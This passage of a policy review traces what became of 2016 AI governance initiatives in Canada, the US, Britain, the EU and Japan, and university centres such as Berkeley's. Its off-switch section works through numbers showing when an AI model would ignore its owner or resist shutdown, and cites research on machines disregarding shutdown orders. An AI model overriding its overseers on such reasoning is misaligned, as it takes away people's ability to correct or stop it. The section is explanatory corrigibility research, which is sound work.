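| Outside review | Continuing access for researchers | Peer review at levels 2 to 4 |
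| Challenge | Public can contest a poor assessment | People can use existing routes to contest a decision about themselves |
| Renewal | On a regular schedule, perhaps every two years | On a schedule, and when the system changes |

A Canadian department can therefore spend years and a large budget on a system before the public sees the assessment. The peer reviewers may be academics or campaigners, but Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) guidance also allows third-party vendors. The 2021 paper *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes Canada's version as a checklist, the kind of result AI Now had feared.

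### What the reviews found

The directive had large gaps at first. It covered only systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and it excluded national security systems (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021). In February 2021, Borthwick reported early signs of a compliance problem. That October, *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk 'damaging public trust'* (Reevely, 2021) reported that the government's own reviewers thought the rules were not broad enough.

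The next review found that the directive set no deadline for publishing an assessment, according to a consultation document from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2022). Departments had to complete the assessment before production but could release it later. The government has since required them to publish it before production too. In 2023 it also extended the directive to systems used inside government, such as hiring software. Further changes, set out in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), require the assessment to be approved before it is published.

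Several agencies now use the assessment. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) mentions employment, transport and veterans' agencies and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. But the government had published only about 20 assessments by spring 2024, when Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario released a list of 303 automated tools in the federal government. Many of those tools would not have needed an assessment, because they were too old or did not help make decisions about people, but the gap still suggests that the published assessments gave a very incomplete picture of the government's automated tools.

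The Logic (2025) reported that the government had promised to publish a register of its AI systems. The first version, published that November, listed more than 400. With a full register, outsiders can look for systems that should have an assessment but do not.

The best evidence that the assessments are useful comes from an immigration and refugee lawyer. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he reads them to learn how the immigration agency uses algorithms in decisions about his clients, including whether they can work or must live apart from their families. He could not question the use of software he didn't know about. The evidence of an effect would be stronger if a department had dropped or redesigned a system because of its assessment, and then published the earlier design.

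AI Now is now an independent non-profit, still led by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West. It has become more sceptical of procedures like the one it proposed. In 2023 it warned that audits could distract from the power of the largest technology companies, which it now treats as the main problem.

### The Harvard and MIT fund

The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund started with $27 million. In its first round, in 2017, it committed $7.6 million to nine organisations, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million*. Of this, $5.9 million went to the two host institutions, the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard and the MIT Media Lab. The others received $1.7 million, although the announcement presented the grants as a way to amplify the voice of civil society.

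According to the MIT Media Lab, the hosts' money was for work on three subjects: the quality of media and information, social and criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles. The Media Lab's criticism of bail algorithms fell under social and criminal justice.

The best-known research the fund supported was probably the Moral Machine, an online experiment about driverless cars. Participants saw imaginary crashes in which a car had to kill one group or another, and chose which. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions and published the results in *Nature* in 2018. People generally preferred to save more lives, to save humans over animals and to save the young over the old, though the strength of these preferences varied between countries.

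A government could not turn the experiment's answers directly into rules. A German ethics commission had already decided in 2017 that cars should not choose between people by age. The experiment reached millions of people, but there is no clear case of a carmaker changing its software because of it.

In March 2019 the fund gave $750,000 to seven projects on AI and the news. Joichi Ito, who had helped direct its money, resigned from MIT that September over his ties to Jeffrey Epstein. The fund's end is poorly documented, but it seems to have stopped making grants, and nobody appears to have published a final account of the full $27 million. Unlike Carnegie Mellon's programme, it had no endowment to keep it going after its founders moved on.

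### Teaching a machine a goal it does not know

Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley wanted to change what AI developers design machines to do. Developers usually design a machine to pursue a fixed goal as well as it can. If they leave something out of the goal, a more capable machine may do more damage. Russell's alternative is a machine designed to do what a person wants while accounting for its uncertainty about what that is.

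The main technical version of the idea is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine learns how to behave by trying to earn rewards, while in inverse reinforcement learning it works out what rewards would explain someone's behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell published the cooperative version in June 2016, two months before the Berkeley centre opened.

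"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game between a person and a machine. Both players try to maximise the same total reward over time, but the reward depends on θ (theta), a quantity only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates them as it watches the person act. It should use what it learns to help the person, rather than adopt the person's preferences as its own. For example, if it learns that someone likes coffee, it should make coffee for them rather than try to get coffee for itself.

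The person also has a reason to teach, as an example adapted from the 2016 paper shows. Suppose a woman values each paperclip at 0.49 and each staple at 0.51. She makes two items while a machine watches, and the machine will then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

If she just makes what she likes best, she makes two staples. This shows the machine that she prefers staples but not how slight the preference is, so it makes 90 more. She then has 92 staples, worth 46.92. If she makes one of each, a machine that expects her to be teaching it will infer that she values both about equally and make 50 of each. She then has 51 paperclips and 51 staples, worth 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own two items and gains about 4 overall.

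Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from her, so it misses the possibility that she is teaching. The cooperative version takes teaching into account, but it requires each player to have a good idea of how the other thinks, and real people are much harder to model than someone making paperclips.

### The off-switch example

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same four researchers, used this framework to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. Suppose a software assistant could delete a folder of old photographs to free up space. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the owner would be pleased, worth +10, and a 0.4 probability that the owner would be very upset, worth −20.

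The assistant can delete the folder, shut itself down, or propose the deletion and let the owner decide. If the owner says no, the assistant stops, and the result is worth 0.

| Choice | Owner would be pleased (0.6) | Owner would be upset (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | +10 | −20 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to an owner who judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6 |

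The assistant does best by deferring to its owner, because the owner has information it lacks and the assistant's goal is a good result for the owner. It has no separate instruction to obey the owner and no survival instinct to overcome.

A machine that is certain has no such reason to ask. If an assistant is sure the deletion is worth +10, it expects +10 whether it asks or not, so it would act alone if asking had even a small drawback. The researchers therefore argued for building machines that remain uncertain about what people want.

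Human error weakens the result as well. Say the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the deletion is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−20) × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

With an error rate of 10 percent, deferring is still worth 4.6. Its value falls to zero at an error rate of about 43 percent, and above that the assistant does better to shut itself down than to ask.

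Suppose a more confident assistant thinks the probability of a good result is 0.9. Acting alone is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, while deferring to an owner who is wrong with probability *e* is worth 9 − 11*e*. If the owner is wrong more than about 18 percent of the time, the assistant expects to do better by ignoring the owner. The owner may be wrong that often when tired or when a proposal is too complicated to understand, which is also when people would most want a reliable off switch.

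These numbers are also all the machine's own estimates. If it wrongly thinks the deletion is almost certainly good, or that the owner is careless, it will override the owner for bad reasons. Ryan Carey made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), which gives examples of a machine ignoring an order to shut down because its assumptions are mistaken. He concluded that designers should not rely on the machine's uncertainty alone. A separate mechanism that forces a shutdown would still work when the machine's estimates were wrong.

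### Whether Berkeley's work shaped current models

Developers now mostly use a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to teach AI models what people want. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. They cited Russell on the danger of giving a machine the wrong goal, but their technique came from earlier research on learning from ratings and rankings.

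Both approaches start from the idea that people can show a machine what they want more easily than they can write it down. But in the standard feedback method, the main model learns to score well against a reward model and does not keep an explicit estimate of what its user might want, so the mathematical reason for accepting the off switch does not apply. A developer can still train the model to accept correction, but this differs from building a machine that accepts correction because it is uncertain what its user wants.

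Berkeley researchers have continued to develop the cooperative approach. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues published AssistanceZero, a system that helps a person build houses in the game Minecraft without being told the design. There were more than 10^400 possible designs, which made the problem far larger than the paperclips and staples example, but the setting was still a simplified world with clear rules. No leading developer is known to train its main models this way.

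The centre may have had more influence through its people. Dragan, who helped write both early papers, became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2024. Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate at the centre, also works on safety at DeepMind, and Hadfield-Menell is now a professor at MIT. Dragan and Shah can influence how Google trains its models, but only records of particular decisions would show that they used ideas from Berkeley.

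The centre is still running. Open Philanthropy, its first main funder, gave it about $11.4 million more in 2021, roughly twice the original grant. The new grant shows that the funder was satisfied with the centre, which was one of the things Open Philanthropy had tried to forecast in 2016. No government has adopted a rule that requires machines to be uncertain about their goals.

### Cambridge after the ten-year grant

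The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, led by the philosopher Huw Price with the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani, had a wider brief. Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* describes ten research projects across four universities and a practical goal of helping people make the best of AI over the coming decades.

In 2019 the centre helped run the Animal-AI Olympics, which adapted tests from research on animal minds for AI programs. The programs had to do things like find food behind a barrier in a simulated arena. A program can be excellent at one game without being able to recognise that an object still exists when it is out of sight, as many animals can. The tests let researchers check for such basic abilities.

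In 2021 the centre also launched a part-time master's degree in AI ethics and society, intended partly for people already working in companies and government. The degree is probably more useful than a research paper to an official who has to decide whether to buy an AI system next month. Its effect is hard to measure without following graduates back to their jobs.

The £10 million Leverhulme grant was for ten years from the centre's launch in October 2016, so it has now ended. No single grant of the same kind seems to have replaced it, though the centre had also found other funders for particular projects. The university instead brought the centre into a larger Institute for Technology and Humanity, set up in 2023, alongside its centres for existential risk and human-inspired AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* lists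 a workshop on "law-following AI" for June 2026.

*$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) named the philosopher Nick Bostrom as leader of the Oxford site, one of the original partners. Oxford closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, after years of disagreement between the institute and the philosophy faculty that housed it.

### Carnegie Mellon's endowment

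Carnegie Mellon's $10 million from K&L Gates mainly paid for positions. Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist, holds one of the two professorships, and Hoda Heidari, who studies fairness and accountability in machine learning, has held the other. The university also began the promised series of conferences in April 2018.

At that first conference, Eric Horvitz disclosed the sales that Microsoft had turned down. The programme has mainly produced trained people. No well-known rule or company policy came from it, and none of its original promises required one.

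### Stanford's century of reports

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, known as AI100, has published three reports. It grew out of a 2008–09 panel on the long-term future of AI, whose questions were too big for a single study, according to AI100. Horvitz and his wife, Mary, funded the study, which Horvitz (2016) described in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* as endowed "for as long as Stanford exists".

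The second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, came out in September 2021, and the third, *AI Goes Mainstream*, in November 2026. According to Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026), the latest panel answered 12 standing questions and compared its answers with those of the 2021 panel. Repeating the questions makes it easier to see how expert opinion has changed.

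The 2016 panel dismissed the idea of an imminent threat to humankind, but the 2026 panel thinks that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Military AI, which was not among the eight areas that the 2016 panel studied, is now transforming active conflicts. The 2026 panel also found that the public has had little say in how companies develop and use AI, even though the technology is reshaping billions of lives.

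Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, put a different judgement in the headline, that AI "is not yet paying its way". Governments and companies have had little time to act on the new report, so the coverage is evidence only that people noticed it.

Five years is a long gap between reports in this field. The 2021 report came out 14 months before ChatGPT, and the panel's next assessment did not appear until 2026. The AI Index, an annual collection of data on research, investment, policy and public opinion, partly fills the gap. People working on AI100 conceived it, and it now runs as a separate project at Stanford. Its ninth edition is Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). Governments and journalists regularly use its figures.

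## What became of the government reports

Governments, unlike the university centres, could direct agencies, spend public money and, in time, pass laws, but most of the official reports of 2016 led to less than they recommended. Later American presidents revised a research plan from that year, while Britain set up an advisory body and then broke it up. The European Parliament failed to get legal status for robots but eventually got a new law on product liability. Japan's eight non-binding principles have the best-documented connection to a later international agreement.

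### Three American documents

In May 2016 the American government set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI under the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy between departments. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, chaired it with Michael Garris, a scientist at NIST. Terah Lyons, who later ran the Partnership on AI, was its executive secretary. The subcommittee took about five months to produce *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which made 23 recommendations on subjects from air traffic control to weapons.

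Officials released the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* on the same day. It covered only government-funded research and set priorities without specifying funding amounts. The seven priorities were long-term research, ways for people and AI to work together, ethical and legal questions, safety, shared data, technical standards, and the supply of researchers.

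The report on jobs followed on 20 December. White House staff wrote that the evidence did not allow specific predictions. AI might have no large new effect on work, or it might leave many more people in need of help and retraining. They did expect at least drivers and cashiers to lose jobs or see them change. The report called for "aggressive policy action" to help people who lost out, but President Obama had only a month left in office.

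### The 23 recommendations

In the table below, "carried out" means that the government did roughly what the 2016 report recommended, whether or not the report was the reason. The numbers are those in the report.

| Outcome by late 2026 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Carried out (7) | Network for officials who work with AI (4); sharing of transport safety data (7); monitoring AI abroad (11); report on jobs (15); strategy for dealing with other countries on AI (20); closer work with them (21); joint planning for AI and cybersecurity (22) |
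| Partly carried out (12) | Open data (2); agencies' ability to use AI (3); technical experts in regulation (5); staff exchanges (6); automated air traffic control (8); rules for driverless vehicles and drones (9); updates from industry (12); basic research (13); study of the AI workforce (14); fair and tested federal systems (16); ethics teaching (18); safety engineering (19) |
| Dropped or never finished (3) | Reports on AI milestones (10); conditions on grants to states and cities (17); one policy on autonomous weapons (23) |
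| Too loose to judge (1) | Using AI for public benefit (1) |

The jobs report (15) is the only one that clearly resulted from the recommendation. That recommendation was also the easiest to fulfill, because a letter at the front of the October report had already announced the jobs report.

The government acted on most of the other recommendations only years later, under later presidents. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, started a network for officials working on AI in 2019 (4). In 2021 the road safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving (7), which went further than the voluntary sharing the subcommittee had in mind.

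The government now both reads about foreign AI and tests it (11). The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and has worked with a British institute to assess Kimi K3's hacking abilities. The public record does not yet show how agencies use the findings.

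Results were more mixed where a recommendation needed steady support. The subcommittee wanted agencies to check that AI was accurate and fair before using it for important decisions about people (16). In March 2024 President Biden's budget office ordered agencies to test such systems and look for discrimination. President Trump's budget office replaced the order in April 2025. The new order kept the testing but dropped the separate duty to look for discrimination, which removed most of what the 2024 order had required on fairness.

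Basic research (13) also did fairly well. The Wilson Center reports that a shared federal pool of computing power and data has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. In 2025 the administration proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of university research, by more than half, but Congress kept most of the money. The subcommittee had also wanted a study of the AI workforce (14). The Labor Department has since published a guide to AI literacy and announced about $50 million in retraining grants, which are more useful than a study to people who need new jobs now.

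Companies do tell the government about their progress (12), but mostly when they choose to. An order that Biden signed in October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. In March 2026 Anthropic's leaders told the White House that a new model was an "unstoppable weapon", according to people involved in the discussions.

The failure on grants (17) probably mattered most of the three to the people whom AI systems judge. Federal money pays for a lot of local police technology, so the subcommittee wanted agencies to make grants conditional on transparency and on evidence that a system worked. In 2021 members of Congress asked the Justice Department which police forces had spent its grants on software for predicting crime. The department replied that it had no specific records of how many recipients of its main police grant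 used such software, so it could hardly have been checking whether the software was fair.

Federal grants have since become a way to discourage state regulation of AI. A December 2025 order set up a process for identifying state AI laws that the administration might challenge, and linked that process to federal grants. A state could therefore lose money for regulating AI, whereas in 2016 officials had wanted to attach conditions to the use of AI.

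The government also never seems to have completed a single government-wide policy on autonomous weapons (23). A 2012 Defense Department directive already required senior officials to review most weapons that could choose and attack targets with lethal force, before development and again before use. The department revised the directive in January 2023, but it binds only that department. The subcommittee may have briefed officials privately on milestones (10), but it did not publish the regular updates that might have warned the public how quickly AI was improving.

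### The research plan

The first Trump administration updated the research plan in June 2019. It kept the seven priorities and added an eighth, partnerships between government, universities and companies. The Biden administration added a ninth, international cooperation, in May 2023. Boast AI, a software company, noted that officials were by then emphasising "trustworthy AI".

The later versions are labeled as updates of the 2016 plan and share an author with it. Lynne Parker, a computer scientist who co-led the group that wrote the 2016 plan, worked on AI policy at the White House from 2018 to 2022, under both Trump and Biden.

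There is also some evidence that the plan had an effect. When the NSF invited universities to bid for its first national AI institutes in 2019, it cited the plan's top priority, long-term research. The NSF might have funded the institutes anyway, but the citation shows that its officials were using the plan to justify spending. Few other documents from 2016 can be tied to spending so directly.

In January 2021 Congress passed a law that requires a strategic plan for AI and an update at least every three years, so the next version was due around May 2026. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) promised an update, and the American Institute of Physics reported that the update's priorities would include better ways to understand and control AI models. But the ten items that the White House science office posted between 22 May and 29 October 2026 do not include a new plan, so the 2023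 version appears to be the latest.

### What each administration changed

AI regulation changed less than it might have when Trump succeeded Obama in 2017, because the 2016 subcommittee had already been cautious about new rules. In February 2019, Trump signed an order to promote American AI. The next year, his budget office told agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly hold back AI.

Biden went further towards imposing binding duties, but mostly through orders and guidance, which could be withdrawn as quickly as they were issued. Trump revoked the main order on his first day back in office. The research plan lasted longer, partly because Congress had written it into law and partly because it placed no requirements on companies.

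The second Trump administration has been more active on AI than the first. More than 10,000 people and organisations commented on its Action Plan, according to the House Science Committee (2026), compared with 161 responses in 2016. The plan describes a "race to achieve global dominance" and makes 103 recommendations.

The Wilson Center checked these recommendations against public records in August 2026. It found that agencies had completed seven, partly carried out 54 and were still working on nine. It could not verify the other 33. Agencies did better where they could satisfy a recommendation by publishing something than where they had to build infrastructure or get others to cooperate. The same was true of the 2016 recommendations. Officials finished the jobs report within ten weeks, but the air traffic system they wanted is still incomplete.

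The administration is now trying to limit state regulation of AI. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. In March the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some of those laws but leave states in charge of matters such as child protection.

This history gives limited support to either verdict on the 2016 wave. Critics can point out that years of weak regulation followed a cautious report. But the introduction and removal of protections depended much more on who was president than on anything the subcommittee had written.

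### The twenty-year forecast

Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, signed the letter at the front of the October report. They thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed the broad intelligence of people in the next 20 years (by October 2036). But they expected machines to overtake people at a growing number of specific tasks. Based on this forecast, the subcommittee concluded that concerns about superintelligent AI should have little influence on government policy at the time.

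The report's view that machines were very unlikely to match people at most jobs by 2036 was a confident one even in 2016. Its reference list includes a survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which the median expert saw a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2040. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the report's view.

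Some prominent forecasters now expect much shorter timelines. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Another group, Sentinel, has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW. If either group is right, the 2016 forecast will fail about eight years before its end date.

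These forecasters follow AI unusually closely and may expect faster change than most researchers do. In a late 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers collectively gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. But that survey is three years old, so its estimates don't reflect progress since then. Even these researchers gave a 10 percent chance of it happening by 2027, which is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" for a period that runs nine years longer.

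The government's language has changed too. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and it announces an era of "super intelligence". The new name is not evidence that machines have become superintelligent, but it contrasts with the view of officials in 2016, who treated superintelligence as too remote to affect policy.

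### Britain's standing commission

The Commons committee wanted its Commission on Artificial Intelligence to be based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The government never created a body in that form, but in November 2017 it announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) with £9 million in funding. The centre opened in 2018 as part of the culture department, with an advisory board of outsiders.

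The CDEI took on much of the work the committee had described, but the October 2016 report was only one of several possible sources. The committee had already called for a Council of Data Ethics in its February 2016 report on big data. In June 2017 the Royal Society and the British Academy, two national academies, also called for a new body to oversee how organisations use data. The centre's name is closer to those two proposals than to a commission on AI. The committee deserves some credit for the idea, but its big data report may have contributed more than the October one.

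The CDEI's most useful work was on openness. In November 2020, after a long review of bias in algorithms, it recommended requiring public bodies to disclose when an algorithm plays a significant part in an important decision about someone. A year later the government published a standard form for these disclosures, which the CDEI had helped develop. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use the form, though they were slow to comply at first. This is one of the few cases in which a government turned an ethics body's specific proposal into a requirement, at least for its own departments.

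The centre itself did less well. Ministers had said they would establish it in law, which would have made it harder to close, but they never did. Its outside board ended in September 2023. In February 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, "to more accurately reflect its mission", according to the official notice *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*. The new name no longer included "ethics", although a minister later told Parliament that the remit had stayed the same (Murray, 2025, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*).

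The unit lasted less than a year under its new name. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) explains that in January 2025 the government moved the unit's work into the Government Digital Service and a unit promoting the use of AI. Work on algorithmic transparency went to the Government Digital Service, according to another parliamentary answer by Murray (2025).

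On 21 July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, closed the parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (informationmatters, *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6*, 2026). Digital transformation went to the culture department, where the CDEI had started (Privacy Laws & Business, *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, 2026).

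Much of the CDEI's work therefore continued in 2025 without the centre. But the committee had wanted a standing commission that could look ahead and give advice the government might not want. Although civil servants can run a transparency register, they are poorly placed to tell ministers publicly that a policy is wrong.

### The European Parliament's robots

Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, wrote the European Parliament's draft report on robots. The Parliament adopted the final resolution in February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. It asked the European Commission for rules on liability and suggested a register of advanced robots, a European agency for robotics and a code of conduct for engineers.

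The most famous idea in the European Parliament's report was electronic personhood. The law already treats a company as a person for some purposes, so it can own property and be sued. The Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, a similar status for the most sophisticated robots, which would then be responsible for damage they caused.

Suppose a robot in a care home drops a patient, whose treatment costs €80,000. If the robot were an electronic person with a fund of €50,000, the patient might have to sue the robot and pay the other €30,000. The manufacturer would have little reason to design a safer robot, because the fund would limit its loss. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics objected to electronic personhood in an open letter to the Commission, partly because it could let manufacturers avoid responsibility.

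The European Commission never proposed giving AI systems legal personality, and in October 2020 the European Parliament itself decided that there was no need to. The idea had attracted so much attention that it may have obscured the more practical parts of the Parliament's earlier resolution.

The Parliament's request on liability got further. One option it put forward was strict liability, under which the victim has to show that the robot caused the harm but not that anybody was careless. Europe's existing strict liability law for products dated from 1985, and it was unclear whether it covered software. The EU adopted a replacement in October 2024, and national laws based on it must apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, nearly ten years after the resolution.

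The new law treats software, including AI, as a product. If a software update makes a robot lawnmower fail to detect a child's foot, the family can claim compensation from the manufacturer without having to argue that an update counts as a product. A court can order the manufacturer to hand over technical evidence. The court can also presume that the mower was defective if a defect is likely but the technology is so complex that the family would find it excessively difficult to prove. The Commission had also proposed a separate law on AI liability, but withdrew it in 2025.

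The Parliament influenced the new liability law indirectly. It probably helped to put liability on the agenda, but it did not design the law. Its 2020 resolution on AI liability cited its 2017 text, and the Commission cited the 2020 resolution when it proposed the separate law. But the Commission also had to review the 1985 law regularly, and the growth of software would have made a revision hard to avoid anyway.

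The link to the AI Act is weaker, and at most indirect. The Act's preamble cites Parliament's October 2020 resolution on the ethics of AI, which in turn cites the 2017 one on robots. The Act's register of high-risk systems and the Commission's AI Office also resemble the register and agency that Delvaux had wanted. But the Act sorts uses of AI by risk and borrows its methods from product safety law, whereas the 2017 resolution was mostly about who should pay after an accident. Delvaux did not work on the Act, having left the Parliament in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed it.

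### From Takamatsu to the OECD

From the start, Japan proposed only a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework for AI, which the other G7 countries agreed to discuss (Tsuchiya, 2018). In April 2016, The Japan Times reported that Sanae Takaichi, the communications minister, would present eight principles to those countries and call for talks involving the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. At the closing press conference, Takaichi said that the G7 should work with the OECD and others on principles for developing AI (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference*, 2016).

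OECD officials have twice confirmed that this started their work on AI. In the Internet Governance Forum's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a transcript of a public session, Karine Perset of the OECD said the organisation's work on AI began after the 2016 meeting, and that Japan had encouraged it to carry out analysis and hold events. In 2024 Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science and technology, told Japan SPOTLIGHT that the work had begun with "a good push from Japan". The OECD had no obvious reason to exaggerate Japan's part, although both officials were speaking to audiences that included Japanese officials or readers.

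Japan also had people working on the OECD principles. Nishigata writes in *Greetings from Hosting Government* that he moved from Japan's communications ministry to the OECD, where he worked from 2017 to 2021 and helped to develop the principles. Osamu Sudoh and Susumu Hirano, who had led the work on Japan's draft guidelines, sat on the OECD's expert group. In November 2018 they presented the Japanese drafts to the group and pressed it to use them, according to Chuo University's *Prof. Hirano and Prof. Sudoh attend the meeting* (2019). Hirano worked at Chuo and Sudoh was about to join him there, so the university had reason to emphasise their success.

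But they were only two of more than 50 experts. The background section of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019 and does not mention Japan's proposal. The two lists of principles overlap only partly:

| Japan's list, 2016 | OECD principles, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability |
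| Safety; security | Robustness, security and safety |
| Accountability | Accountability |
| Privacy; ethics | Covered under human-centred values and fairness |
| Controllability | No separate principle |
| User assistance | No separate principle |
| – | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |

The shared words are too common to show where the OECD got them. Controllability and user assistance were more distinctive, and neither became an OECD principle, although in 2024 the OECD came close to controllability by adding that people should be able to override or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Japan's claim to have shaped the wording is therefore much weaker than its strong claim to have started the OECD's work. The successive drafts from the four meetings could show whether Sudoh and Hirano got anything changed.

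The OECD adopted the principles in May 2019, with the support of its 36 members and six other countries. The following month, Japan hosted the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia. Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who had led its talks on AI, said at the 2019 forum that the G20's principles were identical to the OECD's. Takaichi's proposal had therefore led, in just over three years, to a text that rival powers accepted. Neither set of principles is binding, which probably made agreement much easier.

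One part of the OECD's work, its definition of an AI system, entered binding law. The OECD updated the definition in November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and Sheehan said that the Act had incorporated it. The wording supports him, because both texts describe a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and legislators are unlikely to have arrived at that phrase independently.

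The definition reached the AI Act through the OECD process that Japan had started, though Japan's own 2016 list did not include it. It helps determine which products the Act covers. For example, the Act can cover software that learns from past applications how to rank job candidates, but not a spreadsheet that only adds up their test scores.

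## What separated the lasting initiatives from the symbolic ones

Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) lasted about six years before the government renamed it and then broke it up, but central departments still have to use the disclosure form it helped develop. The Partnership on AI has lasted ten years, and there is no clear public case of a member giving up a product because of it. Survival and influence therefore need separate explanations. Five features might account for either:

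- a specific deliverable, with a person or office responsible for it
- money that the organisations being judged do not control
- a formal procedure for agreeing on a text and revising it
- an outside body that can require others to use the result
- political support that outlasts one government

In the table, "part" means the evidence is weak, indirect or limited to a small group, and a dash means the feature does not really apply. A "no" under effect means only that nobody has documented an effect. Google's council and Microsoft's rulebook came after the 2016 wave but are useful contrasts.

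| Initiative | Output | Use | Effect | Persistence | Deliverable | Independent money | Procedure | Outside body | Political support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 series | Yes | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | No | – |
| Partnership on AI | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | No | Part | No | – |
| AI Now's impact assessment | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in Canada | Untested |
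| Harvard and MIT fund | Yes | Part | No | No | No | Part | No | No | – |
| Berkeley centre | Yes | Part | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | – |
| Cambridge centre | Yes | Part | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | – |
| Carnegie Mellon endowment | Yes | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |
| Stanford AI100 | Yes | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | No | – |
| American research plan | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | – | Yes | Part | Yes |
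| Britain's CDEI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Part | Yes | Part |
| European Parliament's robot resolution | Yes | Part | Part | No | Part | – | Yes | Part | Yes |
| Japan's principles, through the OECD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Part | Yes |
| DeepMind's health reviewers | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | – |
| Google's advisory council | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | – |
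| Microsoft's responsible AI rulebook | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Part | No | – |

These ratings are judgments, and a reasonable person could put several of them one step higher or lower. For example, IEEE gets a "part" for money because many of its members work for companies whose products its standards cover.

Nine of the 15 initiatives are still running, but only two of those, Japan's principles and Microsoft's rulebook, have had a clear effect. Endowments keep the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford programmes going whether or not anyone acts on their work. The Harvard and MIT fund had no endowment and did not last. IEEE renewed its Global Initiative in 2026, although most of the documented use of its standards is still in Austria.

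An initiative may also last longer if it demands little of powerful people. The American research plan placed no duties on companies, and the Partnership on AI depends on yearly contributions from companies that can leave whenever they like. An initiative that avoids burdensome demands in order to survive would achieve less.

### Deliverables, money and procedures

All three initiatives with a clear effect had a specific deliverable and somebody in charge of it. So did the IEEE standards. The IEEE Computer Society sponsored the first project, P7000, and each project has a time limit, so somebody has to finish the work or ask for an extension. The American report on jobs came out quickly because White House staff had a specific document to write.

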